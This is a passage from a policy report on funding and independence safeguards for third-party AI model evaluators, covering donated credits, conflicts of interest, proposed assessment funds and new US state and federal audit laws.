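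Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but require it to let the assessor disclose the purpose and dates of the work. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. It would improve on the silent exits in METR's Frontier Risk Report because the public would at least know that an assessment had taken place.

People with ordinary research credits can already publish without the developer's approval, so they would gain more from a promise in the award letter that the developer won't cancel their credits early because of what they find. Researchers who probe a model's weaknesses also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing done in good faith, would deal with that risk. Under either promise, the developer could still refuse them another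 award.

### Several donors at once

METR receives tokens from at least five companies and says it relies on "a wide range of independent donors" for money. Variety among token suppliers and variety among donors give different amounts of protection.

Having several credit donors makes it less likely that one company could shut an evaluator down, but each developer can still withdraw the funding for tests of its own models. Suppose five developers each give an evaluator $100,000 in credits for testing their own models. If one leaves, the evaluator loses all its funding for that developer's model and none for the others. If the same amounts had come in cash, the evaluator could cut every test by a fifth and still cover all five models.

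Donors can also share an interest. For example, if an evaluator found that all frontier developers monitored their AI agents badly, none of the five developers that give it tokens would welcome the result. Cash donors from outside the industry would probably mind less, unless they owned shares in AI companies.

Another safeguard is to use several evaluators, because if one goes easy on a developer, another may not. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements. Using several evaluators works best when their subjects overlap, because those who examine different systems can't check each other's conclusions.

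### Withheld answers

SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the other tasks, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Its tests also contain canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. SecureBio gives developers summary scores but no solutions to its private tests, so they can't work on particular questions, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

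These precautions protect the score from a donor that has, or could get, the answers, but the developer still receives the questions when the test is run through its API.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying a more secure method in a new programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a sequestered environment (NIST, July 2026). Developers take part voluntarily, so one that expects a poor result can stay away. Hiding the data also doesn't stop a donor from influencing which subjects the evaluator tests or how it describes the results.

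### Equal budgets for every model

Stenstrom and colleagues gave every system the same tasks in the same order, with at most 12 tool uses per task. An evaluator can do the same to avoid favouring the models it can run for free.

Their results show that limits set to be equal may differ in practice. They ran the same open-weight model through two hosting companies, and it scored 26 at DeepInfra and 62 at CoreWeave. DeepInfra rejected requests with more than four images, although the test allowed for thirteen. CoreWeave cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, half the length the researchers had requested. They now check that a service can handle the test before they start. An evaluator using credits could likewise check that the limits on its free account are no lower than those on its paid accounts.

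Evaluators also have to decide whether to give each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. At the prices in AISI's cyber tests, 100 million tokens per model would allow one run each for Claude and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while $85 per model would pay for one Claude run and 71 DeepSeek runs. Either comparison can be fair if readers know which one was used, but credits make equal spending harder to interpret because the evaluator pays nothing for some of the tokens.

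Strictly equal budgets can waste donated credits. In the budget example, the evaluator would have to give up the long tests of A and B because it couldn't afford one for C. A better solution is to rank all three models on the short test and publish the long tests of A and B separately, without a ranking. The credits would still produce new information, and C would not appear to have done worse than A and B on a test it didn't take.

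### Accounts the developer cannot recognise

Inspectors of food factories and nuclear sites sometimes arrive unannounced to see normal conditions. Charnock and colleagues discuss such visits to AI developers but think they would be difficult to arrange. An evaluator of a public model can do something similar more easily by testing it from an account that the developer can't link to the evaluator.

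This would protect against special treatment during the test. A developer that recognised an evaluator's account could give it more computing power than other customers get, or a slightly different model. There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this to an evaluator that used its credits. Such treatment would be hard to detect, though, because the evaluator can't inspect a closed model or the machines it runs on.

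Evaluators cannot stay anonymous when they use donated credits, because the developer issues the credits to a known account and forbids transfers. Metaculus came closest to anonymity when it forwarded requests from entrants with donated credits through its own server. If it sent them all from one account, OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily have told whose bot sent which request, but they would still have known that the requests came from a tournament.

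An evaluator could use credits for most of its runs and buy a small sample anonymously as a check. In the earlier $10,000 example, repeating each of the 200 tasks once through a reseller would cost another $2,000. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each task, the comparison could detect a gap of about 8 percentage points between the two accounts but could easily miss a smaller one.

The check has practical problems. A developer may recognise the questions if the evaluator has already sent them from its usual account, so the evaluator should run the anonymous sample first. Opening an account under a false name may break the developer's terms, and Stenstrom and colleagues found that some companies forbid benchmarking altogether. Buying access through a reseller avoids the false name, but the reseller may impose its own limits.

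### What each safeguard protects

The table's ratings are inferences from the cases above, since there seem to be no experiments comparing evaluators with and without these safeguards. The safeguards protect model coverage least, because most of them don't help pay for tests of a model whose developer gave no credits.

| Safeguard | Choice of tasks | Model coverage | Scores | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
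| No cash from developers | Helps, because salaries don't depend on the donor | No effect | No effect | Helps, but the donor can still withdraw tokens or access |
| Full disclosure of credits | Reveals any conditions on the work | Reveals which models had donated funding | Reveals unequal spending | Reveals any right to review drafts |
| No pay that depends on results | No effect | No effect | Stops rewards for a good score | Stops rewards for a kind report, but not hopes of renewal |
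| Written publication rights | Little effect if the developer sets the scope | No effect | No effect | Can stop a veto, but may allow redactions and delays |
| Several credit donors | Helps a little | Adds the donors' models only | No effect | Makes one donor's departure less damaging |
| Withheld answers | No effect | No effect | Makes training on the answers much harder | No effect |
| Equal budgets | May rule out expensive tasks | No effect | Stops extra tokens or attempts for a donor's model | No effect |
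| Unrecognisable accounts | No effect | Allows tests without the developer's help, if the evaluator can pay | Makes special treatment much harder | No effect |

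## Who else could pay, or could access be made a duty?

When a developer gives away credits, it decides who tests its models. Philanthropists, governments or a fund that all developers pay into could cover the same token bills without giving the developer that choice. But even with that funding, evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer shares it, either by agreement or because a law requires it.

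### The risk of choosing your own examiner

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a standard warning about letting the party being rated pay the rater. Banks bundled risky home loans into securities and paid a rating agency to judge how safe each security was. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, describes how a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could take the same security to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. The crisis had other causes too, but the agencies clearly had a reason to be lenient.

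Shopping around inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security does not deserve AAA, but each agency has a 20% chance of giving it that rating by mistake. If a bank can ask three agencies and use the highest rating, the chance of getting AAA rises to 49%, assuming the agencies make their mistakes independently.

Donated credits differ from a rating fee in three ways. The fee was part of the agency's income, while an evaluator can spend credits only on model use. The bank needed a good rating to sell its security, but a developer can sell its model without a student's paper on it. The bank could also ignore an unfavourable opinion and use a better one, whereas researchers who receive ordinary credits can publish even if they find serious faults.

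But the developer still chooses who receives credits and whether to support them again. Credits most resemble a rating fee when the developer needs the result, for example to cite in a system card, and can keep an unfavourable one private.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. An evaluator that uses a developer's free tokens for its own engineering has a milder conflict of interest, because the developer could respond to a harsh report by withdrawing those tokens as well as the ones for the test.

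### Philanthropic and public money

A philanthropic compute grant, such as the $600,000 that Epoch AI received, gives the developer no say in who does the testing. Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy has helped fill the gap so far but is too small and unpredictable to support a large field of assessors.

Unpredictable funding is a particular problem for benchmarks because they wear out. Esposito and Zhang model how well a single task distinguishes between the best current models as

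d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

θ is the difficulty of the task, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is a function that peaks when θ and c are equal. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the task has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. As models improve, c rises above θ and the task becomes too easy to be useful. If z reaches 0.5, the task is half as informative as it would otherwise be. An evaluator could spend a one-off grant on an excellent set of tasks and be unable to replace them two years later.

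Some philanthropists may also have ties to developers. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $600,000. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, many times the grant. The donor might never interfere, and might have funded the work to expose dangers, but readers should still know about the shares, just as they should know about free tokens.

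Government institutes don't need to please a customer, and they can take on work that credits don't cover, such as building the simulated network for AISI's Zero Energy test. They probably have more bargaining power than a small nonprofit when they ask for an unreleased model. But a new government can cut an institute's budget, change what it studies or discourage it from criticising an important national company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Esposito and Zhang favour lasting public or partly public funding under independent governance, with published procedures and secret test questions.

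### A pool that developers join voluntarily

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give all assessors a protected way to report interference.

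A single $10 million contribution would cover the $320,000 annual token bill from the earlier example for 31 evaluators, but some of the money would go back to the developers as profit on the tokens.

The fund could avoid this by collecting credits as well as cash and choosing who receives them, as Metaculus does for its tournaments. For a wider fund, developers would have to relax their usual ban on transferring credits.

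A voluntary pool also gives each company a reason to let the others pay. Suppose there are five developers, and each $10 million contribution increases public trust by an amount worth $4 million to every one of them. If all five contribute, each spends $10 million and gets $20 million in benefit. But a developer that dropped out would save $10 million and lose only $4 million in benefit. A developer could also leave after a report it disliked.

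Developers may not want to give up control, either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' practices, envisages developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers would decide what those times and depths are. Under the proposed fund, they would at least have to let someone else choose the assessor.

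### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their November 2026 proposal divides the work among several bodies:

1. Lawmakers require companies to pay evaluation fees in advance, on a sliding scale that takes account of the amount of work involved.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kinds of work.
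3. Qualified evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A separately governed fund administrator chooses among the bids through a committee whose members serve fixed terms. It compares prices only among plans that meet the technical and security requirements.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection, whatever the findings are.

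A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more faults. The fund would keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests, and neither the company nor the original evaluator could block them.

The compulsory fees follow the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting money by law but a poor one for assigning evaluators, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

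The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a closer precedent for separating funders from researchers. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund it. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

A company can limit its own power to withdraw support, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. Similarly, a developer that gave an evaluator two years of irrevocable credits could not cancel them early, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer's willingness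 to renew them.

Nobody has tried the full scheme for AI, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies it needs do not exist or have no mandate for this work. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and some also work for companies in the field, so they may benefit from a larger market for evaluation. Still, of these proposals, separating payment from selection most directly addresses the credit-rating problem.

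### What money cannot buy

An evaluator with enough money can test any public model, but it still needs the developer's consent to use an unreleased model, get a higher rate limit or attack a model's safeguards.

Some evaluations also need information that only the developer has. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is often hard to get. Kalkar and colleagues say an evaluator may also need training methods, error records and interviews with staff.

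| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated credits | The developer | The developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| Philanthropic grant | Donors | Donors | Only if the developer agrees |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | By agreement, unless a law requires it |
| Voluntary pool | Participating developers | The fund | By agreement, perhaps as a condition of joining |
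| Compulsory levy | All covered developers | The fund administrator | Only if the law also requires it |
| Duty to give free access | The developer, in tokens | Whoever the law puts in charge | Yes, if the law covers them |

### What new laws say about payment and access

Two American states passed laws on independent evaluation in the summer of 2026, and a bill is before Congress. All three let the developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

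Illinois's law goes the furthest of those in force or awaiting their start dates. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and unlike the earlier laws in California and New York, it requires an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that make very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

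California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by the start of 2028, but does not require developers to hire one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also called the FRONTIER AI Act, would require audits and add a licensing system for evaluators. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to committee. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced.

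| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | The state sets criteria for evaluators by 1 January 2028 | Large developers get a yearly audit from 2028 | Large developers get a yearly audit, and very large ones also get continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed at market rates, but not tied to results | Allowed, but not tied to results | Same rule as Illinois for the yearly audit; no separate payment rule in the section on licensed evaluators |
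| Independence | No operational or management dependence on the company under assessment | Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other | Same rule as Illinois for the yearly audit; licensed evaluators must show independence from the whole AI industry |
| Access | No rule | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | Records, staff and systems that the auditor or evaluator reasonably needs |

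A developer barred from linking pay to results can still hire a different evaluator the next year, and that freedom to switch was the danger with credit ratings. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for the largest developers to shop around for a favorable evaluator. Their evaluators would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. The government could also order another assessment to check the findings.

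Developers have more reason to shop around for a lenient evaluator if a good report brings a legal advantage. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit, which makes a lenient evaluator less valuable to a developer.

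It is unclear how these rules would treat free tokens. If an auditor held $1 million in unused OpenAI credits, which only OpenAI can honour, a court might or might not regard them as a "financial interest". Under the California criteria, an evaluator that could not test without a company's donated tokens might have an "operational" dependence on that company. The FRONTIER Act's funding disclosures could include credits if regulators wrote the rules that way. Lawmakers could settle this by stating whether free use of a model for the test itself counts as a conflict of interest, and whether receiving tokens for other work does.

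A strict independence rule could exclude good evaluators. A regulator might decide, for example, that METR isn't independent of the AI industry because it has received free tokens. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and a ban on free tokens without replacement funding could leave even fewer.

The federal bill could also override the state rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the bill's ban on state requirements targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the Illinois audits might never begin.

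Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment.

### A duty to give free access

The access rules in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act help only the auditor or evaluator a developer has hired, so they would not help a university group that wanted to test the same model. A broader law could require developers to give free use of their models to any evaluator that met public criteria.

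The largest developers could easily afford to meet such a duty. If 100 evaluators each received $320,000 of model use a year, the total would be $32 million at list price. If the marginal cost is 30% of list price, the developers would spend $9.6 million in total, little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An evaluator would also have less reason to soften a report, because the developer could not lawfully respond by withholding the next year's tokens.

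The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. Researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their request is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research". A platform can ask for changes to the request and propose other ways to meet the need. Kalkar and colleagues would send similar disputes over AI evaluations to an arbitration authority with binding powers. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence for a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass an evaluation by withholding information.

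A duty to give free access would need detailed terms, since a developer could otherwise comply by offering only an old model at a very low rate limit. The rules would have to cover model versions, token allowances and speed, and protect accounts used for approved attacks on safeguards. They would also have to require checks on applicants, because a competitor could pose as an evaluator to collect answers for training its own model, and a criminal could do so to look for a working jailbreak. Whoever ran those checks would have some of the power that developers now have over credits.

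### Costs, delays and small projects

The largest developers could easily afford the fees, but the fees could hurt smaller ones, so Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale. The FRONTIER Act limits its licensed assessments to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Delay is a more serious objection. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers. If an administrator allowed four weeks for bids and two more to choose among them, most of the two months would pass before anyone ran a test. Some existing credit programmes are just as slow. The administrator could avoid this delay by appointing evaluators a year ahead and assigning them as soon as a model was ready.

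A central administrator could also come under political pressure, because it would control much of the field's income. A government that disliked a critical evaluator could press the administrator to stop giving that evaluator work. Fixed terms for committee members and published selection rules would make such pressure easier to resist. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether licensed evaluators were independent of the industry. These reports would help detect influence from developers but not from the government.

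Small projects could lose out if developers stopped giving credits once they had to pay a levy. A formal bidding process makes sense for a $500,000 evaluation, but if a student needs $1,000 of tokens, three days of work on an application, valued at $400 a day, would cost more than the award. Most hobbyists who enter forecasting tournaments would not qualify as licensed evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues set aside part of their fund for open grants to new entrants, which could reach some of these people if the forms were short.

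The compulsory fund is best suited to evaluations that regulators or customers rely on, because a lenient evaluator could do the most harm there. For small research projects and competitions, it is simpler to keep the credits and have a university, a nonprofit or an organiser such as Metaculus distribute them.
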